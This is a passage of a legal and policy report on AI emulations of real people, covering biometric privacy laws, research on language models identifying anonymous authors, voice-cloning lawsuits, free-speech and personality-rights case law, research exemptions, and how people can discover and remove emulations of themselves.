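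To sue in federal court, a person must also show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 also had misleading files, but the Court did not consider this a concrete injury because nobody outside the company had seen them. The negotiator is in much the same position as those 6,332. Even if Congress gave her a right to sue over a secret model of her, she would probably have to show that the chain had used it and that this had left her worse off.

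## Does behaviour count as biometric data?

Biometric laws usually require a company to get a person's consent before measuring their face or voice, even if nobody outside the company sees the measurements. A rule like that could prevent someone from building an emulation, whereas the right of publicity mostly applies once the builder shows or sells it. But the rule would only help against a text emulation if a person's way of writing or making choices counted as biometric data.

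The best known of these laws is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Before a private company collects a "biometric identifier", it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written release. People can sue under the act themselves. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park that had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass, although she alleged no further harm. The concrete-injury requirement in *TransUnion* binds only federal courts.

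### What each law covers

| Law | Voiceprint | Face geometry | Gait | Typing rhythm | Writing style | Role of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, "writing samples" are an express exception | Federal courts ask whether the data could identify someone |
| Texas, chapter 503 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | AI developers are exempt unless the system serves to identify a particular person |
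| Washington, 2017 law | Yes, but not from recordings | Probably, but not from photographs or video | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Someone must use the data to identify a person |
| Washington, 2023 health data law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | The data must identify a person |
| California, CCPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Someone must use the data to establish identity, or intend to |
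| GDPR, Articles 4(14) and 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | The data must allow or confirm identification, and Article 9 applies only if that is the purpose |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, according to the European Commission | Not required |

The Illinois General Assembly's definition, in *740 ILCS 14/10*, covers only eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes writing samples, written signatures, photographs, tattoo descriptions and hair colour, among other things.

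The act doesn't explain why it treats a voiceprint and a writing sample differently, but its findings suggest a reason. In 2008 companies were testing fingerprint payments in Chicago's shops and school cafeterias. Legislators observed that someone can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. A voiceprint can also work as a password, and its owner can't get a new voice. A writing sample would rarely have helped a thief get into a bank account. If writing samples had counted, any employer that kept application letters might have needed a written release for each one. The drafters may even have meant samples of handwriting, since the act lists "writing samples" next to "written signatures".

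A columnist might try to get around the exclusion by comparing her columns to photographs. Courts have let people sue over face scans that companies extracted from photographs, even though the photographs are exempt. She could argue that measurements of her sentence length and favourite words are likewise distinct from the columns they came from. The argument would probably fail, because the act lists face geometry as a protected identifier but not writing style. The act also excludes information derived from the things it exempts.

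The GDPR looks more promising, because Article 4(14) includes "behavioural characteristics" in its definition of biometric data. But the data must result from "specific technical processing" and must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. A folder of emails doesn't meet the first condition, but a list of numbers that describes the writer's style might meet both. However, the examples of behavioural biometrics that European data protection authorities gave in 2012 were physical acts such as signing, typing and walking.

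Even then, Article 9 gives biometric data special protection only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. The supermarket chain in Rotterdam already knows who wrote the posts it collected, so it doesn't need to identify her. Its model might still fall under Article 9 if it reveals her health or politics, but not because it captures her manner. The same condition weakens the protection of faces and voices. A company that turns a writer's photographs into a talking avatar wants to imitate her face, not recognise it, so Article 9 may not apply to the avatar either.

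The AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the identification requirement. This matters most for the act's ban on using such data to infer people's emotions at work or in education, which has medical and safety exceptions. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude systems that infer emotions from written text, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that the guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data. The guidelines also extend the ban to inferring intentions. An employer therefore may not use an employee's typing rhythm to infer whether she plans to resign. The ban does not stop the employer from building an emulation of her from her messages and asking it the same question, although the employer would still have to comply with the GDPR.

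### Can prose identify its author like a voice?

If the law protects voiceprints because they can identify people, it seems inconsistent not to protect prose that identifies its author. This argument has become much stronger in 2026.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify who wrote a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. The text and authorship of these reviews had never been public. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 76%. The model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On recent public writing, it was right 87% of the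 time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that models were much better than researchers at picking a paper's author from a few candidates. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the researchers.

A voiceprint can identify an obscure person as easily as a famous one, whereas the models in Desai and colleagues' tests mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It named none of the conference reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar.

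Training a model on one person's writing could get around this limitation. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors (*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, 2025). Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The researchers used the same method to confirm who wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. Training an emulation on someone's messages is much the same process. If the resulting model predicts an anonymous letter unusually well, that is evidence that the person wrote it. The builder may have only wanted something to talk to, but the emulation could also be used to identify the person's anonymous writing.

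Recognition and imitation also seem to go together in general models. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, then asked the same model who had written them. For 166 accounts, the model had both said it knew the user and identified their real comments. It attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 74 of these, but for none of the 149 accounts where it had neither said it knew the user nor identified their real comments. The model was the only judge, so the test doesn't show that the imitations would fool a human reader.

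The weak point in the argument is that these systems don't rely on style alone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had an AI agent try to identify them by searching the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and nine in ten of the guesses it made were right. But the researchers say their approach mainly uses what people write about, such as jobs and interests, rather than how they write. A job title would not normally count as biometric data.

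Desai and colleagues' results suggest that both style and content can identify a writer. They gave Opus 5.5 material from 34 recent papers. It named at least one author for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. When another model paraphrased Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%, but many people could still be identified from the content. Players in the Personal Imitation Game also relied on both style and content.

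Style is also less individual than a fingerprint. Manzo (2026), in *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy*, studied solo-authored papers by 5,803 researchers. Students wrote more like their advisers than like other people in the same field, and students of the same adviser also wrote alike, even if they had studied at different institutions. When an attribution system named the wrong person, it picked the real author's adviser, student, fellow student or lab mate 11 times more often than chance would predict. This makes it harder to say whose consent a company would need to measure a style. But people also pick up accents from those around them, so this isn't a decisive difference between style and voice.

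### Imitating someone without identifying her

The main reply to the argument is that an emulation doesn't identify anyone. A biometric system matches a face or a voice to a person, but the builder of an emulation already knows who the person is and wants to predict what she would say.

This reply works well under Article 9 of the GDPR and in California, where the purpose or use of the data matters, but less well in Illinois. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who did not use Facebook sued over the "face signatures" it had made from his friends' photographs. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta because the signatures could not identify him. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re* in *Delgado v. Meta* explains that the Ninth Circuit also approved an earlier ruling that BIPA applies to a company that could identify someone from a face scan, even if it never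 does.

Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user from Illinois, sent voice messages and made calls through Messenger. Meta argued that it had held only recordings and never used them to identify her. In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta before trial, in a decision unsealed in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). There was evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and its matching systems. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, according to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

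If Illinois added writing style to its list, this test would probably cover a model fine-tuned to emulate someone, because the adapter could help recognise that person's writing even if the builder didn't intend it to.

Since January 2026, by contrast, Texas's biometric law has not applied to developing or offering an AI system unless the purpose is to uniquely identify a specific individual, according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code, Chapter 503. Biometric Identifiers*. The attorney general could argue that a clone of a famous voice identifies the speaker to listeners, but the more natural reading of the exemption is that companies may build such clones as long as they don't use them to recognise people.

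Biometric law would be an awkward way to regulate emulation even if writing did count as biometric data. A rule that required consent for every measurement of style would restrict plagiarism checkers and scholars trying to establish who wrote a disputed play. It would also miss emulations like Park and colleagues', which predicted people's answers almost as well without their phrasing as with it.

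### Lawsuits over AI voices

In May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions under BIPA (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). They allege that companies extracted their voiceprints from recordings, many of them public, to build AI voice products. The defendants are Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung (Biometric Update, *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*). Independent musicians had already brought similar claims against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims*).

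The complaints define a voiceprint as including both the sound of someone's vocal tract and the speech patterns "that person develops over a lifetime: accent, cadence, articulation", as quoted by Common Dreams. If judges accept this definition, some learned behaviour will count as biometric data in Illinois, but only behaviour that people can hear.

These cases may depend on whether training a model creates a voiceprint at all. A company could argue that a model trained on thousands of speakers doesn't contain a measurement of any one speaker's voice. That would be harder to argue about a clone of one person, because many cloning systems convert a sample of the voice into a list of numbers, using methods that engineers first developed for recognising speakers. In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the claims against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal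 Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Other cases show how the facts and the terms of service can matter as much as the definition:

- Users of Lensa, an app that turns selfies into AI portraits, sued its maker, Prisma Labs, over scans of their faces. In 2023 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration because they had accepted terms that required it.
- A Californian's voiceprint suit against Meta failed in September 2026 because the judge found that he had authorised the use of his voice data, according to Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.
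- A suit filed the same month alleges that Zoom's AI Companion collects the voiceprints of people in meetings, as Richards (2026) reports in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*.

Judges have also allowed class actions over older voice assistants to proceed. One covers Illinois residents who have used Apple's Siri since September 2014, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). Another covers 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa.

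Possible damages under BIPA have fallen sharply. Employees of the restaurant chain White Castle scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois amended BIPA in August 2024 so that repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois applied the amendment to pending cases, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. A person can now recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and up to $5,000 if it acted intentionally, as Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains, or her actual loss if that is larger.

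A company that took a million voices could still owe a billion dollars, but one that cloned a single writer might owe her only $5,000 and her legal fees. Under the NO FAKES Act, most companies would owe at least $25,000. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle such a suit over its use of face recognition.

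### With and without the voice

Suppose the writer in the *talking avatar* case lives in Illinois and the company did enough of its work there for BIPA to apply. The company measured her face and voice to build the avatar, so it probably needed her written release before it started. She could sue even if the company never launched the product. In Texas the AI exemption would probably defeat a claim over the same avatar.

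If the company then removes the face and voice and sells the rest as the *named chatbot*, BIPA no longer restricts the product, although the writer could still sue over the measurements the company already took. Removing the face and voice changes much less in the EU, because Article 9 may never have protected them and the ordinary GDPR rules apply to her columns as well as her recordings.

If the firm in the *private forecast* case cloned the negotiator's voice to rehearse against it, Illinois's BIPA, unlike the NO FAKES Act, would probably require her written release. BIPA may also apply to the *home-made chatbot* if its builder clones his former friend's voice from old voice messages. Its definition of a "private entity" includes individuals and, unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for personal use. If he uses only her written messages, BIPA gives her no claim.

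The *workplace stand-in* could involve biometric data even if it only produces text. An employer might build it from emails and recorded meetings, using software that labels each speaker in the transcript. Barnes & Thornburg warn that attributing speech to a person in this way may create a voiceprint. The former employee could then sue over the voiceprint, and BIPA would require the employer to destroy it once it had served its purpose, or within three years of the employee's last interaction with the employer if that came sooner. But the employer could keep the transcripts, so the stand-in would still work.

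## When is emulating a person protected as speech or research?

People have long modelled each other without permission. Before the 2012 presidential debates, Senator Rob Portman studied Barack Obama's arguments and habits of speech, then played him in Mitt Romney's practice sessions. Obama could not have prevented this, and few people would want a law that let him. Biographers work out what their subjects probably thought, novelists give characters a former lover's temper, and satirists invent dialogue for ministers. If all of them needed consent, powerful people could choose who studied and described them.

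An AI emulation can serve the same purposes. A campaign could rehearse against one instead of a senator, and a journalist could question one to look for contradictions in a party leader's promises. In the United States, the First Amendment can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. European courts usually weigh expression against privacy and dignity case by case.

### Copying a person and transforming her

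The U.S. Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire fifteen-second human cannonball act. The Court let him sue because the station had taken "the very activity by which the entertainer acquired his reputation". Lower courts had to decide for themselves how the right applies when someone imitates a performer or tells a story about him.

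The most influential test comes from the California Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Under this test, the First Amendment protects a work that uses a likeness as raw material for something new, but not one in which the imitation is "the very sum and substance of the work". The case concerned an artist who had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for the court, accepted that the drawing was expression and that selling it did not remove its protection, but the artist lost because he had added nothing significant to the comedians' likeness. In 2003 the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm.

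The more accurate an imitation is, the harder it is to defend under the test. Mosk drew on a 1981 decision against an Elvis Presley impersonator, in which a federal court saw little entertainment value in a copy of a performer, however skilful and accurate. The seller of the *named chatbot* promises customers roughly that kind of copy. The seller could argue that the chatbot writes new sentences, whereas the impersonator sang Presley's songs. But Mosk wanted the defendant to express something other than the celebrity's likeness, and the chatbot's replies are meant to be what the writer would have said. A chatbot that exaggerated her suspicion of ministers to the point of absurdity would have a better defence.

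### Football players and film stars

The closest American precedents for interactive emulation come from lawsuits over a video game series, Electronic Arts' (EA's) *NCAA Football*. EA gave each real player an unnamed double with the same build, hair colour and home state, and sent questionnaires to the teams' equipment managers so that the doubles would also reproduce players' distinctive ways of playing. Two former college quarterbacks sued, and in 2013 two federal appeals courts rejected EA's attempts to end the cases early on First Amendment grounds.

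EA argued that users could change the players' appearance and invent whole seasons. In *Hart v. EA* (2013), the Third Circuit rejected the idea that interactivity alone transforms a likeness, because a company could then excuse any imitation by adding an editing feature. Judge Jay Bybee's opinion in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013) relied on a case about the rock band No Doubt. Users of another game could make the band's avatars sing songs the real musicians would have refused, but the avatars were still doing what had made the band famous. A chatbot that imitates a columnist likewise gives opinions, which is what made her known, so letting customers choose the subject probably wouldn't transform her likeness.

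California law also exempts news and accounts of public affairs, but Bybee held that EA could not use this defence because its product was "a game, not a reference source". A service that finds and quotes what a columnist has written would have a good claim to the exemption, but one that makes up her view of a new housing bill is not reporting anything she said. Bybee also said that EA could not defend itself by pointing out that each athlete was only one of thousands it had imitated. Angwin could use this point against Grammarly's owner, which attached hundreds of names to its advice.

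Both rulings concerned visible doubles. Tushnet (2013), in *Keller v. EA*, says the decision depended on the game's visual elements, and mentions another scholar's complaint that the courts discriminate between media. If EA's defence failed because the likeness was visible, a court might give a text emulation the stronger protection that books receive.

Film-makers have done much better in court than game developers. Olivia de Havilland sued over the miniseries *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her giving an interview that never took place. The trial judge found nothing transformative in the series because it tried to portray her realistically. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Olivia de Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018), pointing out that such reasoning would punish more accurate films more severely. It said that a person portrayed in such a work "does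 not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Denies Petition Highlights First Amendment Protection of Docudramas* (2019).

Most commercial emulations seem more like the impersonator and the football game than like *Feud*, although their sellers would prefer to be treated as its makers were. De Havilland's character was on screen for less than 17 of the series' 392 minutes, and the court found no evidence that she was a significant attraction. Viewers were paying for a story in which she appeared. A chatbot called "Ask Jane Smith" contains little except Jane Smith, and its customers pay for her advice. *Feud* seems a better analogy for an emulation that plays one part in a larger work.

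The person's fame can also affect the outcome. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb disposal expert, said that the makers of *The Hurt Locker* had based its hero on him without his consent. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain (2016) ruled against him in *Sgt. Jeffrey Sarver v. Nicolas Chartier*. He reasoned that publicity law restricts speech because of its content, so the state needs a compelling reason to apply it to a film. Unlike Zacchini and the quarterbacks, who had invested in a performance or identity they could sell, Sarver had done his job, and the state had no interest in giving him a financial incentive to live as he already did.

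By this reasoning, a private person could have a weaker claim than a celebrity against the same emulation, even if it distressed her more. Rothman (2016) agrees in *Ninth Circuit Tosses Hurt Locker Case* that the film deserved protection but finds the court's distinction between it and the video game cases unconvincing. The decision makes sense if the right of publicity exists to reward people for becoming famous. It doesn't settle how the First Amendment would apply to a statute that protects privacy.

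Courts have not settled whether an emulation's replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The lawsuit was brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. Nobody chooses a chatbot's exact words, but its developer chooses the material and instructions behind them, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. A satirist who carefully designs an emulation to make a point has a stronger claim to be speaking than a company that lets customers generate an emulation of anyone they name.

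### Is a model speech if nobody publishes it?

The firm in the *private forecast* would compare its model to a file of facts. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled for a company that ran fantasy baseball leagues, in which customers compete with imaginary teams of real players. The dispute concerned the use of athletes' names and statistics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *C.B.C. Distribution & Marketing, Inc. v. Major League Baseball Advanced Media LP* (2007). The court gave weight to this information already being public. It also held that publicity rights protect people against financial loss, "not mental anguish", as quoted in Filewrapper's *Eighth Circuit* (2007).

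A list of a negotiator's past deals resembles a player's statistics, but it is harder to treat a working model of her the same way. EA's doubles also came largely from public information, and Bybee refused to treat this as decisive. He observed that programmers can create a realistic likeness of any celebrity from public data, so a defence on that basis would destroy the right of publicity. He was writing about appearance, but programmers can now use public data to imitate a celebrity's writing too.

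The firm has a better argument under *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. Vermont prohibited this use of the records unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it restricted marketing by drug companies while letting others use the same records for different purposes. The majority said that creating and sharing information is speech, but did not decide whether these records were speech.

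The doctors in *Sorrell* were in a similar position to the negotiator, since companies used their past behaviour to work out what would persuade them. Under *Sorrell*, a state would find it difficult to defend a law that bans such forecasts only when sellers use them for marketing. The majority suggested that a privacy law with a few well-justified exceptions would be easier to defend, so a state could have more success with a general rule than with one aimed at an unpopular industry.

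The firm's main difficulty in claiming speech protection is that it doesn't share its forecast with anyone outside. It could argue that people have to gather information and think before they can speak. Several appeals courts have protected the recording of police officers in public for a similar reason. The argument is good for a journalist who models a minister while researching an article, but weaker for a supermarket chain deciding what to pay for milk.

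Litigation over Clearview AI suggests how a court might approach such a model. The company collected billions of photographs from the internet and measured the faces in them for a facial recognition service. In 2021 an Illinois judge accepted that the First Amendment partly protected this analysis of public photographs. But she upheld the consent requirement in Illinois's biometric law because it served an important interest in privacy and was not aimed at any message. A law requiring consent for emulations could rely on the same reasoning, provided that it targeted the building of a functioning model. A law that covered all analysis of a person's writing would also require biographers to get consent for their notes.

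### Recognisable people in German novels

German courts have had to decide when fiction may portray a real person. In 1936 Klaus Mann published *Mephisto*, a novel about an actor who advances his career by serving the Nazis. He had based the character on his former brother-in-law, Gustaf Gründgens, whose adopted son sued after Gründgens died. The Federal Constitutional Court split three to three in 1971, which left a ban on the book in place. The judges agreed that artistic freedom has limits and that people keep some protection of their dignity after death, though that protection fades as others forget them. They disagreed about whether the lower courts had given enough weight to the book being a novel.

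The court was more protective of fiction in 2007, when it considered Maxim Biller's *Esra*, a novel about a love affair. Biller's former girlfriend and her mother had both recognised themselves in it. The court held that readers should initially assume that a novel is fiction, even if they can identify the people behind it. The more closely a character resembles a real person, and the more intimate the details, the more the author has to fictionalise the character. The judges upheld a ban on the book because it described the former girlfriend's sex life and her relationship with her seriously ill daughter. They found that the unflattering portrait of her mother was not enough to justify a ban.

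Like Mosk's test, this approach favours portrayals that differ from the original. But it also considers intimacy, and it doesn't require the person portrayed to have built up a valuable public image. If the builder published the chatbot, it would therefore protect the former friend in the *home-made chatbot* case much better than O'Scannlain protected Sarver. Her acquaintances would recognise her, the chatbot might repeat her secrets, and the builder would have tried to remove the differences that make a character fictional.

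An artist could still defend an emulation under German law. If a satirical chatbot of a chancellor discussed only her policies, her position would be much closer to the mother's in *Esra* than to the daughter's. A company selling ordinary advice under a writer's name would struggle to persuade a court that its product was art.

### Exemptions for journalists and artists

The GDPR leaves much of this balancing to individual countries. Article 85 requires them to exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression from many of the GDPR's rules where necessary to protect free expression. The exemptions differ across the EU, so a project that is lawful in Sweden may need more care in another country.

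People who don't work for a newspaper can also benefit from the exemption. In *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man filmed police officers taking his statement and posted the video on YouTube. The Court of Justice held that this could be journalism if his only purpose was to give the public information, opinions or ideas, but added that not everything people put online qualifies. A newspaper that tested an emulation of a minister against his voting record and published the results would have a strong claim to the exemption. The negotiator's opponents would have no claim, because they don't intend to tell the public anything. The named chatbot is also a poor candidate, because its customers receive advice in the writer's manner but learn little about her.

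A playwright could probably rely on the artistic exemption from data protection rules to train a model on a politician's speeches while writing a character based on him. But the exemption does not remove the politician's personality rights, so he could still sue over the finished play, and a German court would then apply the reasoning in *Esra*.

### What a university must still do

Suppose a political scientist in Ghent wants to emulate fifty named members of parliament from their speeches and posts, to see whether the emulations can predict how they will vote. The GDPR makes several concessions to research. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which someone first collected the data, and national law may restrict people's rights to see, correct or object to the use of their data if those rights would seriously impair the study. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that people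 develop and use solely for scientific research. The university nevertheless has a good deal to do:

- It needs a lawful basis, such as a public task that national law gives to universities or a legitimate interest.
- It needs an exception under Article 9, because it is processing political opinions. Members have made many of their opinions public themselves, but inferring their religion or health would require more, such as a national law permitting such research.
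- It must tell the members, unless this would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the study. Writing to fifty politicians is easy. The researcher might be able to wait until after the votes if knowing the predictions could change them.
- It should use no more data than the study needs, and replace names with codes where possible.
- It will probably have to assess the risks in advance, because it is systematically evaluating people on sensitive matters.

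Desai and colleagues showed that codes offer limited protection to people whose prose a language model can recognise, so the university should also restrict access to the emulations. Publishing that the emulations predicted 80% of votes correctly would raise few problems. But if the researcher published each member's predicted view on abortion, she would have to rely on the exemption for academic expression and would need good evidence that the predictions were reliable.

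The concessions depend on what the university does with the emulations. If it passed them to a lobbying firm, the firm would be using them for a new purpose and would need its own lawful basis. British law also generally withholds the research exemptions from work done to make decisions about particular people, except for approved medical research.

An American university would have much more freedom. The federal rules on human subjects mainly cover research that involves contact with living people or uses their identifiable private information. They also exclude biography, journalism and historical scholarship about specific individuals. A researcher can therefore often emulate a senator from public speeches without his consent or an ethics board's approval.

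### The dispute over digital replica bills

Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised First Amendment concerns at the committee meeting that approved the NO FAKES Act, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (James, 2026).

Opponents of the bill can draw on both film cases. On O'Scannlain's view, a law that restricts portrayals of real people restricts the content of speech. The bill also applies only to highly realistic replicas, so it penalises realism, which the California Court of Appeal refused to hold against *Feud*. Although the bill excludes news, satire and other kinds of expression, someone who makes a joke may have to prove in court that it was satire, and the operator of a website that hosts the joke may prefer to delete it.

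The sponsors rely on those exclusions to show that the bill leaves legitimate expression alone. Its supporters can also argue that *Feud* was different because viewers knew they were watching Zeta-Jones, whereas a digital replica can pass for a recording of something that happened or replace a performance that the real actress could have sold. This argument is convincing for a fake song or advertisement. But the bill does not accept labels as a defence, and the argument is weaker for a prominently labelled replica, which would deceive nobody and may not compete with any of her work.

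In its 2024 report, the U.S. Copyright Office preferred to have courts balance several factors rather than apply a fixed list of exempt uses. This would be more flexible for an unusual work such as an interactive satire, but the satirist would find it harder to know in advance whether her work was protected.

Such laws are most vulnerable when applied to political speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, after the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The federal NO FAKES bill doesn't directly target election speech as the California law did, but a court could uphold the bill in general and still refuse to apply it to a particular video of a president.

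### Which restrictions are likely to survive?

American courts will most readily uphold rules against false endorsements, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. They will also enforce promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised him confidentiality and then printed his name. Someone who gives an interview on the condition that nobody uses it to emulate her could rely on that decision. Courts will probably uphold most rules about hiring and lending too, since these regulate how a company treats an applicant, whether or not it consulted an emulation.

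Claims against the *talking avatar* have a good chance of succeeding when the company sells it as a substitute for the writer. The game cases and *Zacchini* support her. The *named chatbot* is a closer case because no court has applied those precedents to a text-only product, but using her name to attract customers should count heavily against the company.

A ban on imitating someone's manner of writing or reasoning would be much harder to defend, especially if it applied where nobody used the person's name, because it would cover pastiche and much ordinary literary influence. A ban on modelling anyone from public information could be challenged under both *Sorrell* and the fantasy baseball decision, and it would restrict journalists and campaigns as well as supermarkets. A law that forbade the *home-made chatbot* even in private would also meet strong resistance. In *Stanley v. Georgia*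 (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene films at home, partly because the government has no business controlling people's private thoughts.

European legislators have more room to require consent for emulations, because privacy and data protection are themselves fundamental rights in Europe. They would still need to exempt journalism, art and research. A rule requiring a newspaper to get a minister's permission before modelling him would be hard to reconcile with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects political reporting particularly strongly. Requiring a supermarket to get permission before modelling an employee who is not a public figure would be much easier to justify.

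## How could a person discover an emulation and have it removed?

A person can't use most of the rights discussed so far unless she knows that an emulation of her exists. Published emulations are the easiest to find. In October 2024 Drew Crecente received an automatic Google alert about a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to. Somebody had given it the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, who died in 2006, and the company removed it after the family complained publicly. A cloned voice is harder to find, because nobody can search for it by name. Caixin describes how Li Yao spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report advertisements that use her cloned voice, but new ones quickly replace those that are deleted.

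A person can't find a private emulation of themselves by searching for it. They have to learn about it from the builder, from someone who works for the builder, or through a court.

### Finding an emulation that nobody has published

An access request can uncover a hidden profile. In 2017 David Carroll, a professor in New York, used British data protection law to ask what Cambridge Analytica held about him. The company was a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to predict voters' personalities. It sent him a spreadsheet that included predictions about his politics, but not the data behind them. The British regulator ordered the release of the rest, but he never got it. In 2019, after the business had collapsed, an affiliate, SCL Elections, pleaded guilty to ignoring the order and was fined £15,000.

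A firm that receives a request for "my data" may send only the posts it collected. The supermarket chain's negotiator would do better to ask separately for any prompt that describes her, any database or fine-tuned model built from her writing, and any saved answers about how she would behave.

Two 2023 rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU also help. In a case about Austria's postal service, the Court held that a controller must normally name the specific organisations that received someone's data, so a former employee could ask whether her employer had sent her emails to an AI contractor. In a case about a Finnish bank, the Court held that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, though usually not who they were.

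Firms may also have more records than they realise. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. If a buyer at the supermarket chain asked Copilot to answer as the negotiator, the chain would find it hard to claim it had no record.

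If a firm lies in its reply, the negotiator will probably need an insider's help. The public learned how Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data largely because a former employee, Christopher Wylie, spoke to journalists in 2018. EU law protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of data protection rules to their employer or an authority, but protects them less readily if they go public. An analyst worried about the emulation would therefore be safer telling the regulator than telling the negotiator.

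A person who sues can obtain prompts, logs and models through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, for example, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But American courts normally dismiss lawsuits based only on suspicion, and the defendant holds the documents that would confirm it. A former employee who is already suing over being fired has a better chance, because she may come across the emulation in documents disclosed for that case.

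Even a successful investigation can take years. The dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) started investigating after a newspaper article in 2019. Court documents later revealed the email in which Clarifai's founder had asked for the data. Clarifai deleted the photos in April 2026.

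### What deletion involves

Deleting an emulation of one person is simple, apart from any backups. Removing one person is harder if an employer trained a single adapter on a whole sales team and only one member objects. The reliable solution is to retrain the adapter without that person's messages, which may well be affordable, since adapters are cheap to train.

A general model whose original training included all of a columnist's work may be able to imitate her when a user types her name. She might want the developer to remove what the model learned from her, but retraining it from scratch isn't practical. The developer can instead try machine unlearning. A common method continues training the model so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text, while ordinary training on other text preserves the rest of its abilities.

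Unlearning usually aims to produce a model that behaves like one retrained without the data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers can rarely check this for large language models, because they would have to retrain one for comparison. The survey also describes a growing number of studies on how to remove everything a model has learned about one person or thing, which is closer to what the columnist wants than removing particular passages.

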